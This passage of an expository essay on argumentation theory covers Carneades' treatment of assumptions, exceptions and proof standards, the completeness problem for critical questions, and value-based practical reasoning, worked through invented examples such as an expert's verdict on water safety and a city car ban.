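| Assumption | E is a credible expert. | Dr Rao is a credible toxicologist. |
| Assumption | A is based on evidence. | Dr Rao's verdict is based on evidence. |
| Exception | E is not reliable. | Dr Rao is unreliable, for example because of bias. |
| Exception | A is not consistent with the testimony of other experts. | Other experts contradict Dr Rao. |
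| Conclusion | A. | The water is safe. |

At the start, both parties accept the two ordinary premises, and the other four statements have only been stated. Nobody has offered any further argument.

1. **Opening position.** The ordinary premises hold because both parties accept them. The assumptions hold because nobody has questioned them. Nobody has argued that Dr Rao is unreliable or that other experts disagree, so neither statement is acceptable, and both exceptions hold as premises. The argument is defensible. With no argument on the other side, "The water is safe" is acceptable under all three standards.
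2. **The respondent questions Dr Rao's credibility, without evidence.** "Dr Rao is a credible toxicologist" changes from stated to questioned, so it now holds only if it is acceptable. Nobody has argued for it, so it fails. One failed premise is enough to make the whole argument indefensible, and since it was the only argument for the conclusion, "The water is safe" is no longer acceptable under any standard.
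3. **The proponent answers.** She shows that Dr Rao has assessed drinking water for twenty years, and the respondent accepts this. There is now a defensible argument for Dr Rao's credibility and none against it. The assumption holds again, and the conclusion is acceptable again.
4. **The respondent alleges bias, without evidence.** "Dr Rao is unreliable" changes from stated to questioned. For an exception this makes no difference. There is still no argument that Dr Rao is unreliable, so the exception still holds as a premise and the conclusion remains acceptable.
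5. **The respondent alleges bias, with evidence.** He produces a contract under which the water company pays Dr Rao, and the proponent accepts that it is genuine. This gives a defensible argument that Dr Rao is unreliable, with none against it. The statement is now acceptable, so the exception fails, the argument about the water becomes indefensible, and "The water is safe" is not acceptable under any standard.

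The second move follows the shifting burden theory, and the fourth and fifth follow the backup evidence theory. "The water is not safe" isn't acceptable at the end either, because nobody has argued for it. The contract is an undercutter, so the householder can't conclude either that the water is safe or that it isn't.

So far the choice of proof standard has made no difference, because no statement has had defensible arguments on both sides. Suppose the proponent now replies that outside reviewers checked Dr Rao's work and found no bias. The result then depends on the standard that "Dr Rao is unreliable" has to meet, and on whether anyone ranks the contract above the review:

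| Standard for "Dr Rao is unreliable" | Is "The water is safe" acceptable if nobody ranks the evidence? | And if the contract ranks above the review? |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | No | No |
| Best argument | Yes | No |
| Dialectical validity | Yes | Yes |

A strict standard of proof for the exception therefore makes an appeal to an expert harder to defeat. Under the weakest standard, a respondent can defeat the appeal to Dr Rao with a single defensible argument that Dr Rao is biased, no matter how good the reply to that argument is.

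Lawyers have a similar dispute about presumptions, which Walton and Gordon illustrate with the case of a man who falls on a dark stairway and sues the building's owner. The owner says she had posted him a letter warning that several lights no longer worked. The law presumes that a properly addressed, stamped and posted letter arrives, but the man says he checks his mail every day and never received it. On the "bursting bubble" theory of Thayer and Wigmore, any evidence against a presumption defeats it, so his word can be enough. On the theory of Morgan and McCormick, he has to show that the letter more likely than not did not arrive. The scintilla standard resembles the first theory, and the best argument standard is closer to the second. Walton and Gordon leave open which theory is right, and suggest that presumptions may differ in strength.

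### Who can best get the evidence

Gordon and colleagues describe the choice between calling something an assumption and calling it an exception as a matter of policy, which can vary between fields. The model only calculates the consequences of that choice. Their general principle is that the party with better access to the evidence should have to produce it. They make trustworthiness and agreement with other experts exceptions because finding one instance of dishonesty or disagreement is easier than proving that there are none.

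They justify the two assumptions differently, on the grounds that experts are generally credible and typically base what they say on evidence. This explains why a listener can take these things for granted until someone asks. It doesn't explain why the proponent must answer afterwards, since experts are generally honest too, and yet honesty is on the other list. The principle about access has to explain that, and it works well when the proponent is Dr Rao's employer and has the test results. It works less well for the neighbour, who read about Dr Rao in the newspaper and can no more get hold of the results than the householder can. Perhaps she should still have to answer because she is asking someone else to rely on Dr Rao's word, but that is a different principle from access.

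The principle can also move a question from one list to the other. If the water company cites Dr Rao, it knows whether it pays Dr Rao, and residents may have no way to find out. It would then make more sense to treat Dr Rao's independence from the company as an assumption, so that a resident who only asks about payments is entitled to an answer. The recast scheme is a reasonable default when both sides have similar access to the facts, but a poor one when one side holds the records.

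### Self-defence in a murder trial

The phrase "burden of proof" covers two duties that the law separates. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for an issue to be considered. The burden of persuasion falls on the party who loses the issue if the judge or jury remains unconvinced at the end. The theories about critical questions concern the burden of production. Gordon and colleagues use a murder trial, adapted from Prakken and Sartor, to show that the two burdens can fall on different parties.

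Section 187 of the California Penal Code defines murder as unlawful killing with "malice aforethought", and section 197 makes an exception for self-defence. In the prosecution's argument from section 187, the killing and the malice are ordinary premises, the section's validity is an assumption, and another rule overriding it would be an exception. The defence accepts the killing and the malice. At this stage every statement only has to meet the scintilla standard, so the murder charge is acceptable.

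The defence then argues that section 197 overrides section 187, and calls a witness who testifies that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife. One defensible argument for self-defence is enough to meet the burden of production. The argument for murder holds only if no exception applies, so the murder charge is no longer acceptable.

Next the prosecution calls a second witness, who testifies that the defendant had time to run away. In a criminal case the prosecution has to persuade the jury that there was no self-defence, even though the defence raised the matter. The model therefore applies a new standard to self-defence, under which it remains acceptable unless an argument against it has priority over the best argument for it. Nobody has yet ranked the witnesses, so self-defence remains acceptable and the murder charge still fails. If the jury finds the second witness more convincing,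 self-defence is no longer acceptable and the charge becomes acceptable again.

On its own, the new standard would be far too easy to meet, because a claim of self-defence would satisfy it even if neither side had offered any evidence. The model can use it only because the defence must already have produced some evidence under the old standard.

In a civil case about the same killing, the defendant would have the burden of persuasion on self-defence. If the two witnesses were equally convincing, self-defence would succeed in the criminal court and fail in the civil one. Gordon and colleagues mention O. J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder but later lost a civil case about the same killings.

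Earlier work left the modelling of "beyond a reasonable doubt" to later research. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) defines the standard using weights between 0 and 1, which the audience, such as a jury, gives to each argument. A claim meets the standard if the strongest argument for it outweighs the strongest one against it and exceeds a fixed threshold. The gap between the two must also exceed a second threshold, and the strongest argument against the claim must weigh less than a third threshold. The paper sets no figures for these thresholds, which depend on the rules of each proceeding.

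It also distinguishes a tactical burden, which is an advocate's running estimate of whether she would lose the issue if she said nothing more. According to the paper, only this burden properly shifts back and forth during an argument. The householder and the neighbour each face something like it whenever the other has just made a good point.

### Can a question attack an argument?

Many researchers in artificial intelligence treat a scheme as a rule of inference that allows exceptions. In *Argumentation Schemes in AI and Law*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon attribute to Prakken the view that most schemes are such rules, so that evaluating an argument mainly requires a logic rather than rules of dialogue. On this view, critical questions that need evidence correspond to undercutters. In Verheij's system, which expresses the four roles of critical questions as rules, the information that Dr Rao is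 biased would block the step from Dr Rao's word to the conclusion that the water is safe. An allegation of bias without evidence would have no effect, just as in Carneades.

The approaches treat assumptions differently. In Verheij's system, a condition such as Dr Rao's credibility is a premise like any other, which someone must enter as given or derive from other information. If it is given, the householder's question about credibility changes nothing. Without it, the argument fails even before she asks. Carneades accepts the argument until she asks the question, then suspends it. Walton and Gordon also object that the proof standards in Verheij's system are "hard-wired", so even a slight argument for an exception can defeat an appeal to an expert.

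Gordon and colleagues conclude that logics without a record of the dialogue cannot distinguish the three kinds of premise. This is true of the logic on its own, but if one added a procedure that deletes "Dr Rao is credible" from the given information as soon as somebody questions it, the logic would return the same verdicts as Carneades.

Wyner bases his view that only answers can attack arguments on an account of questions from linguistics, which builds on work by the logician Hamblin. On this account, the meaning of a question is the set of its possible answers, which exclude one another and together cover every possibility. For example, the meaning of "Is Dr Rao honest?" is the pair "Dr Rao is honest" and "Dr Rao is not honest". In the logic Wyner uses, one argument attacks another by contradicting its conclusion or its premises. A question is neither true nor false and contradicts nothing,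 so he calls it a "category mistake" to say that a question attacks an argument.

Some computer models define each critical question directly as an attack on an argument, even if the argument contains nothing for the question to contradict. Wyner points out that one could then define any question as an attack, including one about Dr Rao's taste in music. He would therefore write the content of each legitimate question into the scheme as a premise, so that only an answer that denies a premise could attack the argument.

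Carneades is largely consistent with this advice, since it models the questions as premises and never as counterarguments. Yet the householder's question about Dr Rao's credibility stopped the argument about the water, although nobody had answered that Dr Rao lacked credibility, because the question changed what the neighbour had to prove. Wyner's account does not rule this out, since he deliberately sets dialogue aside. It makes sense to say that a question can suspend an argument and that only an answer can attack it.

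### How Carneades changed

The kinds of premise and the statuses have changed from version to version. *The Carneades Argumentation Framework* (Gordon and Walton, 2006) called assumptions "presumptions". Gordon, Prakken and Walton dropped that name a year later because it conflicted with legal usage. In law, just questioning a presumption does not oblige the other side to prove it. For example, a prosecutor can't remove the presumption of innocence by asking whether the defendant is innocent.

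The 2010 version kept only premises and exceptions. It treated assumptions as statements that the audience takes to be true, and reduced the statuses to claimed and questioned. In the argument about the water, a householder who already trusts Dr Rao's credentials and one who doesn't can therefore reach different verdicts on the same exchange.

Gordon and Walton (2016), in *Formalizing Balancing Arguments*, went further and reduced the three kinds of premise to one. Assumptions are now a list of statements that the program takes as given, and exceptions are undercutters, which can have several premises of their own. The model no longer uses the statuses. To record the householder's question about credibility, the program can remove the statement from the list, and the statement then fails unless someone supports it. In this respect the new model is closer to the rule-based logics than the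 old one.

The 2016 model also allows arguments to vary in strength. Each scheme has a function that calculates an argument's weight. One failed premise defeats an argument completely in the 2007 model, but here it may only reduce the argument's weight, or even increase it. For example, an argument for buying a car because its safety is average gets stronger if the premise fails because the car's safety is high. A scheme for expert opinion could use such a function to give Dr Rao's opinion some weight when the tests covered only three taps, though somebody would have to decide how much.

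The 2016 model also permits circular chains of argument, which the earlier one banned, but this makes its mathematical basis less certain. Gordon, Prakken and Walton had proved that the earlier model gives exactly one verdict on every statement, while the new model's method for evaluating arguments rests on a conjecture that Gordon and Walton had not yet proved. Others have proposed further changes. In *Carneades as a Framework for Informal Logic*, for example, Selinger and Koszowy (2016) suggest modifying the model's account of the audience and its use of proof standards when several separate arguments support one conclusion.

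## When enough questions have been asked

Suppose the neighbour has answered all six questions about Dr Rao. Dr Rao is a respected toxicologist with no ties to the water company, and the town is worried about a solvent spill, which is a matter for toxicology. Dr Rao tested taps all over town and reported that the water is safe to drink, and the county laboratory agrees. The householder may still wonder whether she must accept the conclusion or can keep asking questions.

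Deciding when enough critical questions have been asked is what Walton and Godden call the completeness problem. It takes two forms. One is whether satisfactory answers to every question on a scheme's list are enough reason to accept the conclusion. The other is when, if ever, a respondent has to stop asking and concede.

### Necessary if asked, but never sufficient

A respondent might first wonder whether he has to ask the critical questions at all. Blair once wrote that an argument is cogent only if its critical questions have appropriate answers, which suggests that he must ask them. Walton and Reed described the questions as a memory aid for finding weak points, which suggests that asking them is optional. Walton and Godden take a position in between. They don't require every question to be asked, but the proponent must satisfactorily answer any that the respondent does ask to keep her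 argument acceptable. It must also be possible, in principle, to answer the rest.

A respondent can have good reasons for keeping quiet. In some settings, listeners may accept an argument's conclusion but don't have to. A lawyer, for example, can let an opponent's argument pass without conceding anything, because the jury may draw its own conclusions from the facts in evidence. If the respondent can take back a concession later, he may prefer to move on and return to the question only if the point turns out to be important. He may also have a better objection. A householder who holds a laboratory report of dangerous lead levels has little reason to question Dr Rao's qualifications.

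Good answers to all the critical questions still don't settle whether an argument holds, for two reasons. The first is that new information can always overturn a defeasible argument, so a critic can finish evaluating it only relative to a particular body of information. If a factory upstream has another spill tomorrow, today's verdict on the water no longer applies.

The second reason applies even if no new information arrives. Walton and Godden point to three general tests that Pinto, Blair and Parr proposed in a 1993 textbook: whether the premises are acceptable, whether the link from the premises to the conclusion is acceptable, and whether anything else relevant counts against the conclusion. Some critical questions apply these tests and others concern weaknesses specific to one scheme, but together they don't cover everything the tests do. Suppose several families in one street have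 fallen ill since Monday after drinking tap water. This is evidence that the water is unsafe, but answering the six questions about Dr Rao would not reveal it. The question about consistency comes closest, but it concerns only what other experts assert, and no expert has yet looked into the illness.

Walton's solution is to keep an argument open to questions until the dialogue closes, when the parties weigh all the relevant evidence on both sides. That explains what it means to finish an evaluation, but not when to finish. Unlike a court, the householder has no rules for closing the discussion. In practice, she ends it by filling a glass or buying bottled water.

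### When a respondent has to stop

Walton and Godden do offer a rule for the second form of the problem. Questioning stops when somebody can't meet a burden of proof. If the neighbour can't answer a question, her argument has failed and the householder needn't ask any more. If she does answer, the householder has to show that the answer is inadequate or drop the question.

The rule stops her from repeating a question, but not from asking new ones. She can ask whether Dr Rao tested the water, then whether the instruments were accurate, then who calibrated them. Walton allows sub-questions like these. The distinction between assumptions and exceptions helps a little, because she would need evidence to accuse somebody of tampering with the instruments. But she can ask about calibration without accusing anybody, and there could be a hundred such questions.

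A more useful limit depends on what is at stake. Becker's premise that a conclusion must be reliable enough to act on implies that a critic can stop when no likely answer would change what she does. Someone filling a kettle can probably stop once she knows the water was tested recently, but an engineer responsible for a hospital's dialysis machines has good reason to ask about the calibration too.

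### Gaps in Walton's lists

A list can also leave out a question every critic should ask. In *Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic*, Hansen looked for such gaps by applying his categories to the critical questions in two of Walton's books, from 1996 and 2006.

Every scheme had critical questions about its premises. About a third also had questions about whether the premises sufficiently supported the conclusion. This puzzled Hansen, because Walton holds that an argument that fits a scheme already has enough support to be accepted provisionally. One question for the argument from analogy is whether differences between the two cases undermine the comparison. If a critic must ask this before she has any reason to accept the conclusion, then fitting the scheme does not by itself give her a reason to accept it.

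Both books had too few questions about defeaters, meaning information that would defeat the argument. The 1996 book lacked one for some schemes, and the 2006 book had very few. This is the more serious gap, because a presumptive argument holds only while nothing defeats it. With some schemes, a critic could get a good answer to every listed question without looking for a defeater.

Hansen concluded that the method can't be objectively reliable until every presumptive scheme has such a question. He distinguished this from subjective reliability, meaning that different people reach the same verdict on an argument. He thought Walton's method promising in that respect, since the questions direct everyone to the same points. But such agreement means little if the list is incomplete. Six residents who asked the neighbour the same six questions would probably agree that the water is safe, and all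 of them would have overlooked the sick families.

Lumer's count suggests that the 2008 compendium closed only part of the gap. Of the 168 items Lumer sorted, 81 concern whether a premise is true or how the proponent would justify it, 64 concern undercutters, and only three concern reasons to think the conclusion false. Some items could go in more than one group, as the question about other experts shows, but the lists still direct critics to faults in the argument far more often than to evidence against its conclusion.

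Hansen recommended that every scheme include a question about defeaters and state the generalisation that the argument relies on, which fewer than half the schemes did. He also thought that Walton should decide what a scheme is for. A scheme that only describes a type of argument, which Hansen calls a neutral scheme, always needs questions about sufficiency, but a scheme needs none if fitting it creates a presumption. Walton's lists contain both kinds.

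Hansen preferred neutral schemes, partly because of Pinto's example of a gold ring. A customer in a shop may reasonably accept some sign that the ring is gold, but a court hearing an insurance claim for it would want an expert's opinion. The argument from sign therefore creates a presumption in the shop but not in court. This is a good reason to make the schemes neutral, but Walton would then have to give up the idea that an argument that fits a scheme obliges the respondent to accept the conclusion or object. The proponent would first have to show that her premises were sufficient for the occasion.

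### Whether good answers make a good argument

Lumer's deeper objection is that critical questions cannot determine whether an argument is good, because the outcome depends on who happens to be asking. He holds that a theory of argument should give the same verdict whenever the relevant facts are the same, and that it is effective only if the arguments it approves lead people to justified beliefs.

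A bad argument survives if the listener is gullible and asks nothing, but a sharper listener can defeat it with one question. The argument is the same in both cases, so Lumer concludes that its quality can't depend on how the dialogue goes. People also evaluate books whose authors are dead and can't answer questions. Ian Dove replies that a reader can imagine an advocate of Plato's views and ask whether that advocate could answer. Lumer responds with a case in which Plato overlooks a proposal's side effects, which nobody knew about at the time. Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether the side effects exist, not on what Plato could have said about them.

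Walton and Godden's requirement that the unasked questions be answerable in principle deals with the gullible listener. If Dr Rao ran no tests, the question about evidence has no good answer, and the argument is unacceptable even if nobody asks. But then the argument is bad because the tests are missing, and the dialogue only brings this to light, which is most of what Lumer wanted to establish.

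Lumer also shows that doubts can remain after every critical question has been answered. The scheme for position to know has three critical questions, and two of them just check its premises. If the third, about honesty, becomes a premise as well, then every question just checks a premise. The conclusion could still be false, because an honest source who is in a position to know may not have checked, may have forgotten, or may have a special reason to lie this time. Someone who has asked all the questions still doesn't know how likely any of this is.

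His remedy is the premise that the listener has no better information. This premise also depends on what the listener knows, so Lumer agrees with Walton and Godden that an evaluation is complete only relative to some body of information. But Lumer's listener has to consider everything relevant that she knows, including the sick families, while Walton's list only prompts her to consider certain points. Lumer's reasoning establishes that being a good argument isn't the same as having passed the critical questions. He doesn't try to settle the empirical question of how often people who use the lists accept bad arguments or reject good ones.

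### A general procedure

If scheme-specific lists are bound to have gaps, one alternative is a single list for all arguments. Yu and Zenker proposed one in 2020 and argued that it is both complete and usable. They began with Toulmin's model, in which data support a claim by means of a warrant. An opponent can attack the data, the claim, the warrant, the step from the data to the claim, or the warrant's support for that step. Yu and Zenker reduced these five targets to premises, inference and conclusion, which gives three questions: are the data correct, does the claim follow if they are, and is the claim correct? These closely resemble the three tests in Pinto, Blair and Parr's textbook.

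Yu and Zenker then divided the second question into four and the third into two. One of Toulmin's examples illustrates their terms: Petersen is a Swede, and a Swede is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic, so Petersen is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. The subject of the data is Petersen, the category is Swedes, and the claim's predicate is "not a Roman Catholic". The critic asks the seven questions in order and, after each one, follows the instruction that matches her answer.

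| Question | Yes, or a clear answer | No | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are the data correct? | Go on | Reject | Reject |
| 2. To which category does the arguer mean to assign the subject? | Go on | – | Reject |
| 3. What relation is supposed to lead from the data to the claim? | Go on | – | Reject |
| 4. Does everything in the category necessarily have the predicate? | Accept | Go on | Go on |
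| 5. Is the subject an exception within its category? | Reject | Accept | Go on |
| 6. Can anyone offer further relevant data? | Add them and return to question 1 | Go on | Reject |
| 7. Are there other arguments against the claim? | Weigh the arguments for and against | Accept | – |

The argument about the water has to be reworded before it fits, because its premises are about Dr Rao and its conclusion is about the water. In the reworded version, the data are that a toxicologist has claimed "The water is safe", and the conclusion is that this claim is true. The category then consists of claims that experts make within their own fields.

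The householder confirms that Dr Rao is a toxicologist and did say this, so the data are correct. She can name the category, but to do so she has to check Dr Rao's field, because the claim wouldn't belong there if the danger were bacteria. The supposed relation is that claims in this category are normally true. Experts make mistakes, so the claims aren't necessarily true, and she goes on to the fifth question. The exceptions she can think of are claims by dishonest or biased experts, claims without evidence, and claims that other experts dispute. She can continue in three ways.

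- **She finds that Dr Rao was guessing.** The claim is an exception, so she rejects the argument.
- **She finds that Dr Rao is independent, tested the taps and has the county laboratory's agreement.** The claim is not an exception, so she accepts the argument and stops.
- **She can't find out how Dr Rao reached the verdict.** She looks for further data, such as test records. If she finds some, she adds them and starts again. If she is sure that there are none, she asks whether there are other arguments against the claim. If she can't tell whether there are any more data, she rejects the argument.

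### The early exit

If we add the families who have fallen ill, the householder in the second case stops before she reaches either of the questions that could bring them up, and she concludes that the water is safe. In the third case, she knows less about Dr Rao, so she keeps looking and may well find them. The procedure therefore has the perverse effect of making her less likely to look at the evidence on the other side the more thoroughly she has cleared Dr Rao.

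A defender could say that Dr Rao's claim is an exception after all, because the illness puts it among expert claims that other evidence contradicts. But then the householder has to search for contrary evidence just to answer the fifth question, which makes the last two nearly redundant. The defender would also be confusing a rebuttal with an undercutter. The illness is a reason to think that the water is unsafe, but it doesn't reveal any fault in Dr Rao's honesty or methods.

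A critic can safely stop after a "no" to the fifth question only if the list of exceptions includes every way an expert's claim can turn out false. She may stop too soon if the list is short, but she could hardly ever be sure that the answer was "no" if it were complete.

Stopping at the fourth question is safer. If the data are correct and the relation holds without exception, the claim must be true, and any argument against it contains a mistake. A strong counterargument is still worth hearing, because the critic may learn from it that she answered the first or fourth question wrongly.

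The fifth question is easy to repair. A critic who answers "no" should go on to the seventh question instead of accepting the argument. The householder would then hear about the sick families and have to weigh their illness against Dr Rao's verdict.

The procedure is also stricter than Walton's account. Walton lets a listener rely on a presumptive argument until something counts against it. Under Yu and Zenker's rules, a householder who can't tell whether Dr Rao's claim is an exception has to look for more data. If she can't tell whether more data exist, she has to reject the argument, even though she has found nothing against it. She has to start again with each new piece of data, so she finishes only when nobody can offer any more. The end of the evaluation therefore depends on the evidence available, as it does in Walton and Godden's answer.

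### Whether the questions need schemes

Yu and Zenker meant their general list to help theorists work out better questions for particular schemes. Hernández would separate the two altogether, arguing that people can have critical questions without schemes. Hernández objects on theoretical grounds to the assumptions behind the idea that a scheme supplies the questions for evaluating arguments of its type. The practical objection is that the usual theory falls short when people apply the questions to real arguments. Hernández sketches an alternative theory that explains what critical questions do in terms of how a discussion develops.

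The sick families show the appeal of this approach. A critic raises their illness because she knows about it, not because the neighbour cited an expert, and the same point would count against an argument from analogy with the next valley's water. Schemes can also misdirect a critic. If she treats the argument about the vaccine and infertility as an argument from sign, the questions for that scheme hardly make sense, though she can see without them that the claim about infertility is doubtful.

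But people in a discussion don't always raise the doubts they should. If the householder and the neighbour both admire Dr Rao, perhaps neither will think to ask whether there were any tests. A list of questions written in advance helps most when everyone already agrees, because that is when people most need reminding.

A general list covers more arguments, since it applies to the 49 schemes in the compendium that have no critical questions and to arguments that fit no scheme. But it may be less complete than it seems. *Bridging dialogic pedagogy and argumentation theory through critical questions*, which offers a general set of questions for classrooms, calls its own framework only "(mostly) comprehensive". A list can also be complete because its questions are so broad that the critic has to think of the specific problems. "Is the subject an exception?" covers bias, guesswork and disagreement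 among experts, but it mentions none of them. The exceptions that the householder considered came from Walton's six questions. Without those questions, she might have answered "no" only because no exception occurred to her.

*The assessment of argumentation from expert opinion* (2011) describes a similar trade-off, calling Walton's questions useful but fairly unsystematic and the pragma-dialectical framework systematic but fairly general. Its solution is to put Walton's questions into that framework. Combining specific and general questions would also improve Yu and Zenker's procedure. The critic would use the scheme's own questions to look for exceptions and, whatever she found, would then ask whether anything else counts against the conclusion. For Dr Rao's argument, she would add the question "Is there any other reason to think that the water is unsafe?" to Walton's six.

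## Checking an argument for action, question by question

A councillor says, "The city should ban cars from its centre, because that will cut air pollution." The argument about Dr Rao concluded that something is true, but this one concludes that somebody should act. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, use an idea from the philosopher John Searle to explain why this difference matters. People try to make their beliefs fit the world, so there is a right answer about how dirty the air is. When they act, they try to make the world fit their desires, and two well-informed people can want different things without either being mistaken. Checking the councillor's argument can therefore settle some points for everyone, but others only for people with particular priorities.

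### Walton's scheme for practical reasoning

Walton's scheme descends from Aristotle's practical syllogism. The table gives the 2008 version, as Lumer quotes it, next to the councillor's argument.

| Part | Wording | Car ban |
|---|---|---|
| Major premise | I have a goal, G. | The city has the goal of cutting air pollution. |
| Minor premise | Carrying out this action, A, is a means to realise G. | Banning cars from the centre is a means to cut air pollution. |
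| Conclusion | I ought, practically speaking, to carry out A. | The city ought to ban cars from its centre. |

The councillor left the major premise unstated. Her argument also fits the argument from positive consequences, but the questions for practical reasoning are more useful here because they ask about alternatives. There are five:

1. **Other goals:** What other goals does the city have that might conflict with cutting pollution?
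2. **Alternative means:** What else would cut pollution?
3. **Efficiency:** Which of these actions is the most efficient?
4. **Feasibility:** Is it practically possible for the city to ban cars?
5. **Side effects:** What other consequences would a ban have?

The list of critical questions in Walton's 1996 book had none about efficiency. The book gave the scheme in two forms, one for an action that is necessary for the goal and one for an action that is sufficient. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) treats the first as a special case of the second, in which there are no alternatives. A car ban is not the only way to cut pollution, so the councillor needs the second form.

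### Result, goal and value

Atkinson and her co-authors think "goal" is ambiguous. In their example, someone in Liverpool takes the 1.30 train to London to say goodbye to a friend who is leaving for Australia. The traveller's goal could be to reach London by 4.30, to see the friend, or to honour the friendship. Each goal has different alternatives to the train. The traveller could reach London by car, see the friend by driving straight to Heathrow, and perhaps honour the friendship with a phone call and an apology.

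The scheme separates the result of an action from the goal, which is the part of the result people want, and from the value, which is their reason for wanting it.

| Part of the scheme | Car ban | Stated? |
|---|---|---|
| In the current circumstances | The air in the centre is polluted, largely by cars. | No |
| we should perform this action | Ban cars from the centre. | Yes |
| to achieve new circumstances | People no longer drive in the centre. | No |
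| which will realise a goal | There is less air pollution. | Yes |
| which will promote a value. | Public health | No |

The value is a guess. The councillor may want cleaner air because it attracts tourists, in which case she might settle for cleaning up the main square.

Splitting the goal also creates more questions. For example, Walton's question about alternatives becomes three, because another action could produce the same result, reach the same goal through a different result, or promote the same value through a different goal. Atkinson and her co-authors expanded Walton's four questions of 1996 to sixteen, partly by adding questions about whether the argument's own claims are true. In *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007) added a seventeenth because the result of an action often depends on what other people do.

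| What is in dispute | Questions |
|---|---|
| The facts | Are the circumstances as described? Are they possible? Is the action possible? |
| The causal link | Will the action have the stated consequences? Will these include the goal? Are the consequences possible? Is the goal achievable? Could other people's actions lead to a different result? |
| The value | Does the goal promote the stated value? Is it a legitimate value? |
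| The choice among alternatives | Could another action have the same consequences? Could another achieve the same goal? Could another promote the same value? Does the action have a side effect that harms this value? Does it have one that harms another value? Does it promote another value? Does it rule out an action that would promote another value? |

The 2006 and 2007 papers sort the questions differently from this table and from each other, although both keep the seven in the last row together. For example, the 2006 paper treats a disagreement about whether a goal promotes a value as a dispute about what is true, while the 2007 paper treats it as revealing a difference in how people value things. Both can be right, because whether cleaner air improves health is a medical question, but people who agree about every effect of a car ban may still disagree about whether it makes a city freer.

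Seventeen questions are a lot to handle. Atkinson and colleagues built a program that let two people argue by choosing moves based on the sixteen, but found that casual users needed to know the theory to pick the right move. They then built a website, Parmenides, which takes people through the justification for a policy and asks at selected points whether they disagree. Someone without such a website could start with one question from each row and ask the others in that row if the answer is doubtful.

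### Which questions need evidence

Walton and Godden examined who has to supply evidence when somebody questions a practical argument. They used an older version of Walton's scheme with five premises. Put in terms of the car ban, these are:

- The city's goal is to cut pollution.
- At least one of several possible actions is necessary for this.
- The city has selected the ban as an acceptable one, or the most acceptable.
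- As far as the city knows, nothing unchangeable prevents a ban.
- Cutting pollution is more acceptable to the city than not banning cars.

Walton and Godden found that the critical questions about an argument for action don't divide into assumptions and exceptions. Each question corresponds to a stated premise, which suggests that the respondent can ask it without evidence, but each can also serve as an objection. So they make the burden of proof depend on how the respondent raises the question. He can ask about side effects without evidence, but he needs evidence to claim that there are bad ones.

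A city can commission a study of side effects much more easily than a resident can, so "none that I know of" is a weak answer from a councillor who hasn't looked.

### The check

Suppose a resident questions the councillor. The city, the evidence and all the figures are invented. He starts with the facts, as Atkinson and her co-authors recommend, because there is no point comparing remedies for a problem that may not exist.

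He asks whether the air in the centre is really polluted, and whether cars are to blame. The councillor produces measurements showing that nitrogen dioxide is above the legal limit and that cars emit 40 per cent of it. Buses and vans emit most of the rest. Her premise holds, but a ban on cars can remove at most 40 per cent of this pollution. The city has the legal power to close streets, so a ban is possible.

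The causal link is weaker. The resident asks the seventeenth question, about what other people will do. According to the city's traffic model, half the drivers would switch to buses or bicycles and half would take the ring road around the centre. The air would get cleaner in the centre and probably dirtier along the ring road, so the councillor has to narrow her claim from "cut air pollution" to "cut air pollution in the centre".

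That change raises a doubt about the value. Whether the ban improves public health depends partly on how many people breathe the air in each place. There is a large school on the ring road, and nobody has compared the two numbers. The councillor can't answer, so this step of the argument remains unjustified.

The resident next asks about alternatives. The councillor says she can't think of a better one, so he has to name one, and he suggests charging drivers to enter the centre. She replies that a charge would remove fewer cars, and he points out that it would raise money for buses. Both are right, but these points don't show which policy is better.

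Finally, he raises a side effect and supports it with letters from disabled residents who drive to the centre because they can't use the buses. The councillor accepts the point and exempts disabled drivers. She adds that a ban would make the streets quieter. Atkinson and Bench-Capon include a question about such benefits, but answering "yes" challenges only the stated reason for an action, not the action itself.

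These answers cover only the period just after the ban, and the 2007 version of the scheme was likewise limited to an action's immediate effects. Atkinson and Bench-Capon extended it to later effects in *Taking the Long View*. *Computational Modelling of Practical Reasoning Using Transition Diagrams* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Al-Abdulkarim, 2016) lists the kinds of reason this adds, such as goals that an action makes achievable later and risks that arise only afterwards. For example, the councillor could argue for the ban on the grounds that streets without cars might one day have room for a tram line, but she would need evidence that the city could pay for the trams.

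Before the check, the argument consisted of one premise and a conclusion. Afterwards it looks like this:

| Statement | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The air in the centre is over the legal limit, and cars emit 40 per cent of the nitrogen dioxide. | Added | Supported by measurements |
| The city has the power to ban cars. | Added | Supported by law |
| A ban will cut air pollution in the centre. | Original premise, narrowed | Supported by the traffic model |
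| The air along the ring road will probably get dirtier. | Added | Conceded by the councillor |
| Overall, the ban will improve public health. | Added | Unjustified |
| With an exemption for disabled drivers, the loss of access is acceptable. | Added | Unjustified |
| The ban is better than a charge. | Added | Unjustified |
| The city should ban cars from its centre, except those of disabled drivers. | Original conclusion, amended | Not yet established |

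The three unjustified statements are all comparisons. More facts would help, especially with the first, but the other two also depend on how much people care about health, access and money.

### Ranking the values

Walton's questions can reveal an alternative to an action but, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out, they give no reason to call it better or worse. Their solution is to have the audience rank values. One argument's attack on another succeeds unless the audience ranks the value behind the attacked argument above the value behind the attacker. The argument for the car ban promotes health and the disabled drivers' objection defends access, so the objection fails for people who rank health above access. Everyone has to rank truth first, so nobody can dismiss the traffic model because its predictions are unwelcome.

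Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the method to a British debate about reducing road deaths, assuming that speed cameras would slow drivers down and that lower speeds would save lives. Cameras intrude on privacy, while the alternative, driver education, costs money. A government that ranks its budget first, then life, then freedom should install cameras. If it ranks its budget first, then freedom, then life, it should do nothing, because it can't afford education and won't accept cameras. If it ranks life above both the others, either policy is defensible, and they lean towards education because it spares people's privacy.

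The ranking shows what the two sides disagree about, but it leaves out how much of each value is gained or lost. Someone who ranks health above access must accept the ban even if it improves health only very slightly and shuts thousands of people out of the centre. Most people don't rank values this way, since they would give up some access for a large gain in health but not for a tiny one.

### Lumer's objection and his replacement

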